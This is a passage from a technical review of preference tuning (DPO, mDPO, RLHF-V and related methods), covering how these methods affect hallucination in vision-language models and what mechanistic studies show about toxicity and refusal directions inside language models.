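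CHAIRₛ depends even more on length. If each mention has an independent 10% chance of being invented, a description with eight mentions has a 57% chance of containing an error, and one with four mentions has a 34% chance. CHAIRᵢ would be 10% for both, though it is also lower for short descriptions if most errors come late.

LRV, a model tuned on 400,000 demonstrations, seems to show this effect. Its developers reduced hallucination by limiting the length of its answers. When Yu and colleagues tested it, 32.3% of its descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 50.5% for another model, Muffin. But the share of mentioned objects that were invented was only slightly lower, at 22.3% for LRV and 24.5% for Muffin, and LRV's answers scored much lower for informativeness.

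### 1,400 corrected answers

Yu and colleagues designed RLHF-V, their set of about 1,400 human corrections, to keep shallow biases and random differences in wording out of the pairs as far as possible. Annotators took an answer written by Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter model, and rewrote only the parts that didn't match the picture, rather than ranking two separate answers. The corrected answer became the chosen one and the original the rejected one, so the two shared most of their wording. Corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About two fifths of the corrections concerned objects, and most of the rest concerned positions, numbers or attributes such as color.

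Ordinary DPO gives every token the same weight, although only the corrected ones carry the annotator's judgment. Yu and colleagues therefore replaced the log-probability of an answer, log π(y|x), with a weighted average:

(1/N) · (sum of log p over unchanged tokens + γ · sum of log p over corrected tokens)

Here p is the probability of each token given everything before it, and γ is 5. N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. If 10 of an answer's 60 tokens are corrections, N is 50 + 5 × 10 = 100, and the corrections carry half the weight instead of a sixth. Dividing by N also corrects for length, much as SimPO's averaging does.

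The researchers made two other changes at the same time. They first tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of short questions about pictures, answered by people. They also stopped cropping the training pictures at random, because cropping can remove an object that the answer mentions. People then marked the errors in answers to 146 prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers with each kind of error.

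| Training | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Muffin) | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| VQAv2 only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| VQAv2, then pairs with ordinary DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| VQAv2, then pairs with the weighted loss | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

The preference pairs account for all of the drop in object errors, from 50 answers after VQAv2 tuning to 32. They account for about half of the overall drop in errors, while VQAv2 tuning brought most of the improvement on numbers. The weighted loss made little difference, since it left 81 faulty answers and ordinary DPO left 84. Restoring random cropping raised the overall error rate to 59.6% but lowered object errors to 18.5%, so the change in cropping doesn't explain the improvement on objects.

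On Object HalBench, which asks for detailed descriptions of 300 pictures, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, and the share of object mentions that were invented fell from 24.5% to 7.5%. The ablations didn't include this test, so it isn't clear how much of this larger improvement came from the pairs. Training on VQAv2's answers, which are only a few words long, might also have shortened the descriptions.

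Training on 200 of the corrections reduced errors about as much as training on 2,200 ranked pairs from another dataset.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether models invent objects that suit the scene. They took the ten most common objects in each of four scenes (living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and streets) and compared how often a model invented them in that scene and in pictures generally. The rate rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 1.7 points for RLHF-V. The researchers conclude that RLHF-V is less prone to this error, but it invented these objects much less often to begin with, and both models' rates rose by about 43% in relative terms. By this relative measure, RLHF-V makes fewer mistakes overall but is just as likely to be misled by the scene.

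### Training with the pictures deleted

In each RLHF-V pair, one answer is better because it fits the picture better, but the answers in most preference data differ in many other ways. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested in *MDPO* whether DPO uses the picture at all with such data. They tuned Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 pairs from Silkie, a dataset of answers from 12 image-reading models. They measured the effect with MMHal-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers to 96 questions about pictures on a scale from 0 to 6.

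DPO raised Bunny's score from 2.11 to 2.28. Tuning the original model again on the same questions and answers, without the pictures, produced about the same score or even a slightly higher one, so the improvement didn't depend on having pictures in the training data.

DPO's loss doesn't depend on why an answer won, so a model can learn to favor longer, more careful or more plausible answers without using the image. Answers from 12 different models offer many clues like these to which one won.

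DPO's gain was only 0.17 points on 96 questions, so the experiment couldn't have detected a modest contribution from the pictures. Both versions of the model also saw the pictures during the test, so the experiment doesn't show that either version ignored them when answering. However, DPO's score didn't improve steadily as Wang and colleagues added more pairs of the same kind.

### Making the picture the only difference

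Wang and colleagues' remedy, mDPO, adds a second comparison in which the answer stays the same and the picture changes:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺|m⁺, x) / π₀(y⁺|m⁺, x)) − β log(π(y⁺|m⁻, x) / π₀(y⁺|m⁻, x)))

Here x is the question, y⁺ the chosen answer, m⁺ the original picture and m⁻ a random crop of less than 20% of it. Since the same answer appears on both sides, its length and tone can't lower the loss. If training makes the answer three times as likely with both pictures, the two logarithms are equal and the loss stays at 0.693. The loss falls only if the answer's probability, relative to the starting model, becomes higher with the full picture than with the crop.

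mDPO adds this term to the ordinary DPO loss, along with a third term that penalizes the model if the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was at the start. Trained this way on the same 10,000 pairs, Bunny scored 2.96. Without the picture comparison it scored 2.36, and without the third term 2.50, so both contributed, but the picture comparison contributed more.

Replacing the crop with an unrelated picture lowered the score to 2.81 and raised the share of descriptions with an invented object from 27.0% to 40.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that an unrelated picture is too easy to recognize as wrong, so the model learns less from the comparison.

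About half of mDPO's lead over DPO came from questions with a false premise, such as asking for the color of an object that isn't there. Bunny scored 0.83 on these before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. To answer them well, a model has to rely on the image over the question, although a general tendency to challenge premises would also help. On questions about objects' attributes, the score fell from 3.92 to 3.08. Each type has only about a dozen questions, so these figures are rough. The overall gain was smaller for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored 2.19 before training, 2.14 after DPO and 2.39 after mDPO.

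Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) point out a mathematical flaw in the new term in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*. In the derivation of DPO, the constant Z cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt. The new term compares two different pictures, and the picture is part of the prompt, so a difference between Z(m⁺, x) and Z(m⁻, x) remains. mDPO drops this difference. The term may still help in training, but it no longer follows from the Bradley–Terry model.

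There is also a practical concern, which is that a model might learn to recognize crops and give any full answer a lower probability when it sees one. Liu and colleagues' alternative avoids both problems. They take two similar pictures, m and m′, and a good answer to the same question for each, y and y′. With r(m, y) standing for β log(π(y|m, x) / π₀(y|m, x)), the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(m, y) − r(m, y′)) − log σ(r(m′, y′) − r(m′, y))

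Each answer is right for one picture and wrong for the other, so a preference that ignores the pictures can't lower the total loss. If y leads y′ by 0.5 whichever picture the model sees, the first term falls from 0.693 to 0.474, but the second rises from 0.693 to 0.974, and the total rises from 1.386 to 1.448.

The full method combines this loss with ordinary DPO and two smaller terms. Liu and colleagues compared it with DPO and mDPO by training LLaVA-1.5-7B with each method on the same 21,400 picture-and-question pairs, a dataset above the small range.

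| Test | Before | DPO | mDPO | Symmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench score (0 to 6) | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.71 | 2.89 |
| AMBER yes/no questions, % correct | 71.8 | 71.3 | 80.6 | 82.6 |
| Object HalBench, % of descriptions with an invented object | 56.5 | 12.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

AMBER's yes/no questions cover objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Ordinary DPO did not change accuracy on these questions, but it reduced invented objects in descriptions more than either of the other methods. A model can evidently mention fewer invented objects without getting better at telling what is in a picture. Liu and colleagues suggest that their machine-written training captions had little fine detail and so suited yes/no questions better than long descriptions. Another possibility is that ordinary DPO led the model to describe less.

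### Better descriptions or shorter ones

Coverage figures help to test that explanation. If a model only wrote less, and errors were equally common throughout its descriptions, the numbers of real and invented objects would fall by the same proportion. Wang and colleagues report coverage for mDPO on AMBER's description task. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) also reports coverage, for LLaVA models trained with DPO on preference pairs that needed no human labels.

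Han and colleagues noticed that a model may describe a potted plant that isn't there and then, when asked whether the picture contains one, correctly answer no. In a manual check of LLaVA-1.5-7B, 94% of these "no" answers about objects were right. They had the model write three descriptions of each picture, asked it about every object it had mentioned, and chose descriptions with fewer "no" answers over those with more. They used a similar procedure for answers to questions.

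The table gives CHAIRᵢ and coverage before and after training. The last two columns are estimates calculated from these averages, assuming that the number of real objects mentioned is proportional to coverage.

| Model and training | Pairs | CHAIRᵢ | Coverage | Real objects | Invented objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 10,000 | 9.8, 7.9 | 75.6, 74.1 | −2% | −23% |
| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 10,000 | 9.8, 4.9 | 75.6, 67.4 | −11% | −58% |
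| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 10,000 | 7.4, 6.5 | 51.8, 55.1 | +6% | −7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 10,000 | 7.4, 4.4 | 51.8, 52.4 | +1% | −42% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Han and colleagues | 46,564 | 7.8, 2.0 | 51.4, 50.2 | −2% | −76% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Han and colleagues | 95,343 | 7.9, 5.5 | 63.1, 59.7 | −5% | −36% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, EOS | None | 7.8, 5.1 | 51.0, 49.1 | −4% | −39% |

In every row, invented objects fell by much more than real ones. With mDPO, Bunny left out about a ninth of the real objects it used to mention, far too few to explain why invented ones fell by more than half. LLaVA-1.5-7B left out none on average.

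The last row complicates this. EOS, whose results Wang and colleagues list for comparison, uses no preference pairs and instead changes when the model ends its answer. It removed about 39% of the invented objects and 4% of the real ones, nearly matching mDPO on the same model. This means the errors must be concentrated in parts of a description that a model could leave out, presumably toward the end. Learning when to stop could therefore reduce invented objects much more than real ones, even if the model relies no more on the image.

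Han and colleagues' 76% on LLaVA-1.5 is well beyond what EOS achieved. But their method also favors short descriptions, because it ranks descriptions by the number of "no" answers, and a longer description has more chances to receive one. Ranking by the proportion of "no" answers would have removed this advantage, but it worked less well when they tried it. None of these comparisons holds description length constant, and coverage doesn't show whether the model left out colors, positions or other details.

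Yu and colleagues' RLHF-V results are harder to assess because they don't include coverage. Wang and colleagues' comparison gives the RLHF-V model the lowest coverage of any model, at 46.1%, but doesn't include Muffin before preference training. After that training, GPT-4's grades for detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3, while informativeness on MMHal-Bench rose from 33.4 to 40.0.

Conversely, training a model to give more detail can increase its errors. Yu and colleagues tuned their model on 1,200 long image descriptions by GPT-4V, a stronger model, using them as demonstrations rather than preference pairs. The model then mentioned about 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of answers with object errors rose from 21.9% to 45.2%. It had learned to write at GPT-4V's level of detail without being able to recognize as much in the images.

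### A readiness to answer "no"

Yes/no questions remove the effect of answer length, but a model can score higher on them just by favoring one answer. On AMBER's questions about whether an object is present, the right answer is always "no". Han and colleagues' training raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on these from 71.5% to 91.7%, which could mean that the model got better at recognizing what is in an image or just that it said "no" more often.

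The other questions suggest that both happened. On questions about relations between objects, the model answered "no" in 86.8% of the cases where that was correct, up from 60.2%. But it also rejected many true statements, and its accuracy on these questions fell from 73.9% to 64.5%. On attributes, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 76.5%, so some of the improvement was probably real.

A similar shift may explain why, in Liu and colleagues' results, ordinary DPO left LLaVA's accuracy on AMBER flat but raised its F1 score from 74.5 to 82.6. The F1 score here measures how well a model identifies the cases that call for "no". The same shift might explain part of mDPO's gain in accuracy.

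### Can corrected text teach a model to look?

In 2026, the debate shifted to how preference pairs are made. *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) claims that pairs made by correcting text, as in RLHF-V, send only a weak signal to the parts of a network that process images.

Their argument starts from DPO's update, which is proportional to the difference between two gradients:

∇ log π(y⁺|m, x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|m, x)

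A gradient gives the direction in which to change a model's parameters to make an answer more likely. If someone creates y⁺ by changing a few words of y⁻, both answers depend on the picture in nearly the same way. Their gradients for the vision-related parameters therefore nearly cancel, and those parameters hardly change. If y⁺ came from a clear picture and y⁻ from a damaged one, the answers should depend on the picture to different degrees, leaving a larger difference between their gradients.

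This effect is hypothesized from assumptions rather than measured. Zhang and colleagues assume that a network's parameters can be divided into vision-related and language-related ones, and that answers which depend more on the picture produce larger vision gradients. Their bound on the update also relies on the two answers being similar, but that similarity would equally limit how much the language-related parameters change. Some cancellation is also desirable. If a correction changes "two dogs" to "three dogs", the shared words should cancel, leaving the number, which a model can determine only by looking at the picture.

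Zhang and colleagues' own method creates 5,446 pairs from RLHF-V's pictures and questions, but not its human corrections. For one kind of pair, the model writes the chosen answer after seeing the picture alongside an enlarged view of the relevant region, and the rejected answer after seeing the picture with part of that region removed. For the other kind, the chosen answer comes from a clean picture and the rejected one from a noisy copy. An extra loss term rewards the model if the chosen answer is more likely with the enlarged region than without it.

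The researchers compared this with ordinary DPO on the human corrections.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Before | DPO on human corrections | P²-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench, % correct | 48.2 | 51.3 | 55.6 |
| Attention inside the answer's region, relative to outside | 14.7 | 15.6 | 18.7 |
| Accuracy when attention is well focused, % | 66.3 | 65.7 | 70.1 |

The last two rows come from TextVQA, a dataset of questions about text in pictures, with the location of each answer marked. They fit the claim, because the human corrections hardly changed where the model looked and didn't help it read the text there.

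The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, though. People made the RLHF-V pairs by correcting answers from a different model, Muffin, whereas the P²-DPO pairs came from LLaVA, the model being trained. With only one of its two kinds of pair, P²-DPO scored 51.1% or 52.1% on HallusionBench, about the same as the human corrections, so its advantage depends on combining them. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B, P²-DPO scored 58.6%, slightly below the 59.1% for DPO on the human corrections.

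Zhang and colleagues also added noise to the pictures in POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if objects are present. At a moderate noise level, their tuned model scored more than 4 points higher than the original. The tuned model also did better on clean pictures, so its stability under noise is unlikely to come from ignoring the pictures, which would make any model's answers perfectly stable.

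### Checklists instead of final answers

Preference pairs can also reward a model for using the image if the judge checks what an answer says about it. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues at Huawei (2026) had language models write a checklist, or rubric, for each question. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3, and a judge gives an answer full, half or no credit for it. The answer's score is the weighted sum.

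For example, a question might ask which month in a chart had the highest sales, and the rubric might give 3 points for naming June and 1 point for reading June's sales correctly. An answer that names June but misreads its bar would score 3, while one that gets both right would score 4. A filter that checks only the final answer would treat them as equal.

The team tested both kinds of filter by training Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an image-reading model, with DPO on pairs of its own answers. The test questions have known answers and cover science diagrams, charts and reasoning about pictures.

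| Training | AI2D (diagrams) | ChartQA | M3CoT (reasoning) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 82.3 | 77.0 | 81.1 |
| Pairs filtered by final answer | 78.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 75.8 |
| Pairs filtered by rubric | 86.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 82.7 |

So preference pairs chosen only by whether the final answer is right can make a model less accurate, while pairs chosen with more detailed checks can make it slightly more accurate. The experiment doesn't show why checking only final answers did harm, but one plausible reason is that it accepted answers reached by guessing or misreading the picture.

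In a second, larger experiment, the tuned model averaged 61.0, compared with 52.4 for what the paper's abstract calls a "style-constrained baseline". This baseline is the original model with an instruction to answer concisely, and it had no preference training. The scores come from Huawei's own benchmark.

| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Perception | Understanding | Knowledge | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
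| Original | 56.3 | 74.1 | 71.9 | 51.5 | 59.5 |
| Told to be concise | 55.7 | 68.6 | 61.0 | 42.9 | 52.4 |
| Told to be concise, after rubric-based DPO | 62.8 | 77.0 | 71.3 | 51.6 | 61.0 |

The fairest measure of the training's benefit is the 1.5-point gain over the original model, not the 8.7-point gain over that model when asked for shorter answers. Asking for shorter answers lowered the reasoning score by about 9 points but barely changed the perception score. After training, reasoning only returned to its original level, while perception rose 6.6 points above its own. A gain in perception is what one would expect if the model had learned to read images better. Longer answers are unlikely to explain it, because the training data consisted of concise answers.

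This is some of the better evidence that preference pairs can improve how a model uses an image, but it probably doesn't apply to small datasets, because the experiment drew on a pool of 300,000 questions with rubrics, and each question could supply up to four pairs.

### Same question, different picture

The most convincing evidence that a model relies on a picture is that its answer changes correctly when the picture changes. HallusionBench comes close to testing this by having a model answer the same question about different versions of a picture, such as a chart and an edited copy. Its strictest score counts a question only if the model answers correctly for every version. If two versions have opposite correct answers, a model that ignores the picture always fails, and one that guesses at random passes a quarter of the time. Giving longer answers or tending to say "no" doesn't improve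 this score.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 13.9% by this measure before training, 16.7% after DPO on RLHF-V's human corrections and 26.4% after P²-DPO. Liu and colleagues used a different grader and got lower scores throughout. In their tests, the same model scored 4.0% before training, 7.3% after ordinary DPO, 6.8% after mDPO and 7.3% with the symmetric loss.

Ordinary preference pairs raised the score by about 3 points in both studies, which suggests that they make a model rely on the image a little more. Methods built around altered images added almost 10 more points in one study and none in the other. Even the best of these models failed about three quarters of the questions.

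## What changes inside the model?

The evidence so far comes from models' answers. Researchers can also compare a network's internal computations before and after tuning, which may show whether training added new computations or changed how the model uses existing ones.

A language model represents each input token as a vector, often with a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, a block of units called an MLP transforms the result, and the layer adds both outputs to the vector. After these layers, a final linear layer multiplies the resulting vector h by a matrix W to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The model then converts the scores into probabilities.

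### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. To find out whether a model represents toxicity, for example, they collect its activations h on toxic and harmless texts and fit a vector w and a number b so that

P(toxic) = σ(w · h + b)

is high for the toxic texts and low for the others. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, did this with GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters, and 561,808 labelled online comments. On comments held back from training, the probe was right 94% of the time.

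A good probe score means that the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The model may still not use it when generating text. The probe may instead be detecting something that merely accompanies toxicity, such as capital letters. The score also needs a baseline, since a classifier that labels every comment harmless would be 90% accurate if 90% of the comments were harmless.

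The probe may also have memorized its training examples. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to test for this. Researchers give every word a random label, so that "river" always counts as A and "seven" as B, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are meaningless, the probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's label. Suppose a probe tells nouns from verbs with 97% accuracy. That score is poor evidence about the model if the same kind of probe gets 95% on the random labels, but much better evidence if it gets 60%. Memorization is less of a concern for the toxicity probe, which had about 1,000 weights and over 500,000 training comments.

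A control task doesn't show that the model uses the information, so researchers also have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of w from the model's last-layer activations while it continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245. The direction w therefore affects what the model writes, although changing activations artificially may have effects that never occur in normal use.

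### Toxic units that stayed in place

Lee and colleagues then examined how DPO makes GPT-2 less toxic. They focused on the MLP blocks, whose output is a sum over units:

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢ vᵢ, with mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Each unit has a key kᵢ, which determines how strongly it responds to the incoming vector x, and a value vᵢ, which it adds to the result. The function f keeps the response close to zero unless x matches the key. The researchers selected the 128 units whose values were most closely aligned with the probe's direction. Many of these units raise the probability of insults or swear words.

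They made 24,576 preference pairs from Wikipedia sentences for training. In each pair, the chosen answer was GPT-2's ordinary continuation, and the rejected answer was one they had steered toward toxicity. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs, so this is one of the few studies of DPO's effects inside a model that falls within the small-dataset range. The toxicity score fell to 0.208.

DPO hardly changed the parameters. Each kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction. The toxic units were still there but responded less, because tiny changes across many earlier units added up to a shift in x away from the toxic keys. To confirm that DPO had bypassed these units without removing them, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of just seven toxic units by 10. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO.

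Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), a team that included Lee, later confirmed in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that the toxic units survive, but disputed how much of the improvement comes from bypassing them. They used the same 24,576 pairs to train four models with 355 million to 8 billion parameters. In each untuned model, they then set the activations of the 256 most toxic units to their average level after DPO. If those units were responsible for the improvement, this should have reproduced most of it. In a second test, they did the same for every MLP unit that DPO had moved away from toxicity.

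| Toxicity score | Untuned | After DPO | Untuned, 256 toxic units changed | Untuned, all helpful units changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |

The toxic units account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and only about 2.5% in Gemma. The rest of the effect is spread across the network. Just over half of all units moved the output away from toxicity, and their combined effect slightly outweighed that of the others, which moved it toward toxicity. The test in the last column beat DPO in two models partly because it left out the units that moved the output toward toxicity.

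Small changes in the parameters sometimes came with large changes in prediction. Llama's MLP values also kept a cosine similarity of 0.99, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly a model predicts what comes next) rose from 7 to 15.

### Knowledge, truth, refusal and confidence

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, studied properties closer to competence than toxicity is, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared each pretrained model with a version after SFT and with the developer's released assistant. These assistants went through full post-training pipelines, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference tuning, let alone that of a small preference dataset.

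To locate factual knowledge, the researchers ran a model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and on a false one that put Seattle there. They then reran the false statement with one activation copied from the true run. If this shifted the model's output toward "TRUE", that activation carried information about the fact. Maps of the influential positions and layers were almost identical before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher for the Llama models. But each map averages over many statements and sets the weaker effects to zero, so it can show where a model processes facts of a given kind, but not whether two models store the same facts.

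Activations copied from the pretrained model into the tuned one nearly always worked, but activations copied the other way often failed. Post-training had kept the old representations usable and also developed new ones.

Du and colleagues computed a direction for truthfulness by subtracting a model's average activation on false statements from its average on true ones. This direction hardly differed between the pretrained model and the assistant. On six sets of statements, the pretrained Llama model's direction was about as accurate a probe of the assistant's activations as the assistant's own direction. Adding either direction to the assistant's activations flipped its true-or-false answers equally well.

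Competence can change even when the direction doesn't, though. The pretrained model's direction classified 81% of statements about cities correctly when applied to the pretrained model's activations, and 96% when applied to the assistant's. Post-training had evidently separated true statements from false ones more clearly along that direction. On the other five sets of statements, the two accuracies were within 4 points of each other.

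Refusal did change. Adding the Llama assistant's own refusal direction to its activations made it refuse all 100 harmless requests, while adding the pretrained model's direction made it refuse only 8. The fourth property was confidence, or how much probability a model gives to the token it picks. The researchers suspected that the difference in confidence came from "entropy neurons", units that can raise or lower confidence without changing which token ranks first. But these were largely the same units before and after post-training, so the difference remains unexplained.

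### Does DPO add one fixed direction?

If tuning only changed a model's manner, its effect on the activations might be very simple. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, set out an argument to this effect, which they credit to 2025 work by Raina and colleagues. Suppose two answers first differ at one token, y⁺ in the chosen answer and y⁻ in the rejected one. Each token's score is the product of h with that token's row of the final matrix, written e. The constant that turns scores into probabilities is the same for both tokens and cancels, leaving

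log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) = (e⁺ − e⁻) · h

The most direct way to widen this gap is to move h along e⁺ − e⁻. Raina and colleagues proposed that DPO as a whole does roughly this with a single direction d for all prompts:

h after DPO ≈ h before DPO + α d

where α is the size of the shift. As Jafari and colleagues point out, the first equation is exact, but it covers only one token and its direction depends on which two tokens are being compared. Getting from there to one shared direction takes a further approximation.

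The fixed-shift approximation is plausible for a habit such as opening warmly, where the preferred words are similar from one prompt to the next. It can't work for the correct result of a calculation. Moving every activation toward "400" and away from "301" would help with the problem about numbers below 1,000 but hurt accuracy on problems with different answers. A fixed shift could still improve accuracy indirectly by making the model more likely to work in steps.

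There is little direct evidence for a simple shift. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, copied activations from Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into the pretrained version, one layer at a time, and measured how much this favored the chosen answers in 80 preference pairs. Copying the middle layers had the largest effect, and four components of one layer's activations reproduced nearly the whole effect. But the paper gives the share of variation in those four components as about 15% in one place and 98.6% in another. If the higher figure is correct, the result is unsurprising. The experiment also covers only one pair of models, and the tuned one is a released assistant, not the product of a controlled DPO run.

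Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, asked instead which concepts preference training acts on. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. A language model had labelled these features with descriptions such as "paragraph beginnings". The researchers froze two Gemma 2 assistants and trained only a small adapter that turns features up or down at one layer. They used SimPO's loss rather than DPO's, and trained on UltraFeedback, which is not a small dataset.

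They then switched off parts of the adapter to see which ones had lowered the loss.

| SimPO loss | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without changes to honesty, safety and ethics features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |

The adapter lowered the loss mainly through features for punctuation, lists and other layout, which supports the suspicion that preference data reward style. But it also badly damaged the models. The larger one's GSM8K score fell from 75.7 to 0, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. An ordinary SimPO version of the same model, with all its parameters trained, scored 77.8 on GSM8K, so the preference data alone can't have caused the collapse. Ordinary training may also rely less on style than the adapter did.

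### The opening of an answer

Preference tuning also seems to affect the beginning of an answer more than the rest. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, GEM workshop, 2025) compared a DPO-tuned Llama-3-8B model with its SFT starting point, token by token. The two models' predictions differed most at the beginning of an answer and became much more alike as it went on.

As with URIAL's token-shift analysis, agreement later in the answer doesn't mean that the starting model would have ended up there by itself.

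Qi and colleagues also ran a training experiment that avoids this problem. They cut the ends off both answers in all 80,000 pairs of a preference dataset, then used DPO to tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the shortened pairs.

| Share of each answer kept | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 21.45 |
| 100% | 24.90 |
| 50% | 25.19 |
| 40% | 24.85 |
| 33% | 23.51 |
| 25% | 21.13 |

The second half of each answer added nothing measurable to the win rate. The first quarter alone wasn't enough to produce the full gain, so the model also learned from text after the opening words. The full gain was only about 3.5 points, and an LLM judge decided all the comparisons.

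The result may not carry over to preference pairs that teach correctness. In the paper's example, which asks whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, each answer gives its verdict in the first sentence. But in the counting problem, cutting both solutions in half could delete the step that leads one to 400 and the other to 301.

### Retraining only the final layer

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of post-training is superficial. They left a pretrained model unchanged except for its final matrix W, to which they added a trained matrix ΔW. If h is the input to the final matrix, the new scores are (W + ΔW)h. They trained ΔW so that these scores gave nearly the same next-token probabilities as the developer's aligned model, by minimizing the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities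 are.

The final layer works on one position at a time, and can't combine information from different tokens. Whatever the modified model recovers of the aligned model's performance therefore comes, in Chen and colleagues' terms, from "superficial knowledge", which restyles the output without changing how the model processes its input. (The method drew criticism in 2026, which the next section takes up.)

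The training used about 3,100 questions with no preference labels, so this wasn't a small preference dataset. The aligned models being imitated were released assistants such as Llama-2-Chat, whose preference training was far larger.

For Llama 2, the new final layer recovered the whole improvement in safety and toxicity. Harmful answers to dangerous requests fell from 66% to zero for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 80% to zero for the 13-billion-parameter model, matching the chat versions. The paper reports an average recovery of 58% for mathematics and 78% for truthfulness, although the figures in its results table give about 80% for truthfulness. The next table gives the GSM8K and TruthfulQA scores for all four models tested.

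| Pretrained model | Mathematics: before, new final layer, aligned | Share recovered | Truthfulness: before, new final layer, aligned | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7, 14.0, 23.0 | 53% | 34, 66, 68 | 94% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6, 22.6, 32.4 | 62% | 23, 55, 71 | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.4, 27.7, 44.0 | 25% | 33, 64, 75 | 74% |
| Qwen-3B | 63.8, 67.0, 72.3 | 38% | 40, 65, 74 | 74% |

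The truthfulness scores are based on only 100 questions, so the differences between models in that column may be noise. On the 1,319 mathematics questions, the final layer clearly recovered less for Mistral than for Llama 2.

One sample problem was to find the total cost of three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The pretrained Llama ignored the quantities and added the three prices to get $203. With the new final layer, it worked out the cost of each item correctly but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat version got the right total, $694. In another problem, a man runs three sprints three times a week, and the modified model left out the number of times a week. Chen and colleagues infer that the remaining gap is in the ability to reason and to combine information from the context, which is consistent with the limits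 of a final layer. They had only a few such examples, though, and say they don't fully understand the gap.

### A small change that makes a model work in steps

The new final layer is superficial by Chen and colleagues' definition, but it raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy in mathematics from 3.7% to 14.0%. In a typical change, the modified model began its answer with "To find", where the pretrained model would have begun with a heading mark, and then set out the calculation in steps. The final layer can't combine information across tokens, but every token it selects becomes input for all the layers below it at the next position, so a different first word can lead to a different calculation.

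Some of the gain may have come from the model stopping at the right time. The marking program takes the last number in an answer, and the pretrained model sometimes kept writing numbers long after it should have finished. But stopping at the right time can't explain why the model began multiplying prices by quantities.

A further experiment suggests that the skill was already in the network. Chen and colleagues learned a similar adjustment from the 7-billion-parameter models' token scores and applied it to the 13-billion-parameter model without retraining. The adjustment raised accuracy by 7.4 points in the smaller model and by 10.2 in the larger one, which had more ability to draw on.

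Such effects can be large. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems when it works in steps and 5% when it answers at once, and that its first token decides which it does. If it starts in steps 10% of the time, its accuracy is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5%, or 12.5%. Raising the score (logit) of the token that starts stepwise work by 4.4 increases the chance of a stepwise start from 10% to 90%. Accuracy then rises to 72.5%, almost six times as high, with no other change to the network.

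## If the ability was already in the model, has competence changed?

Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 12.5% to 72.5% only because one token became more likely, as in the previous section's example. The model learned no mathematics, but a student who uses it now gets right answers most of the time, which wasn't true before.

Much of the argument about the superficial alignment hypothesis comes from the ambiguity of the word "competence". Some researchers ask how much information a model gains from tuning, and others ask how far a user can rely on the model.

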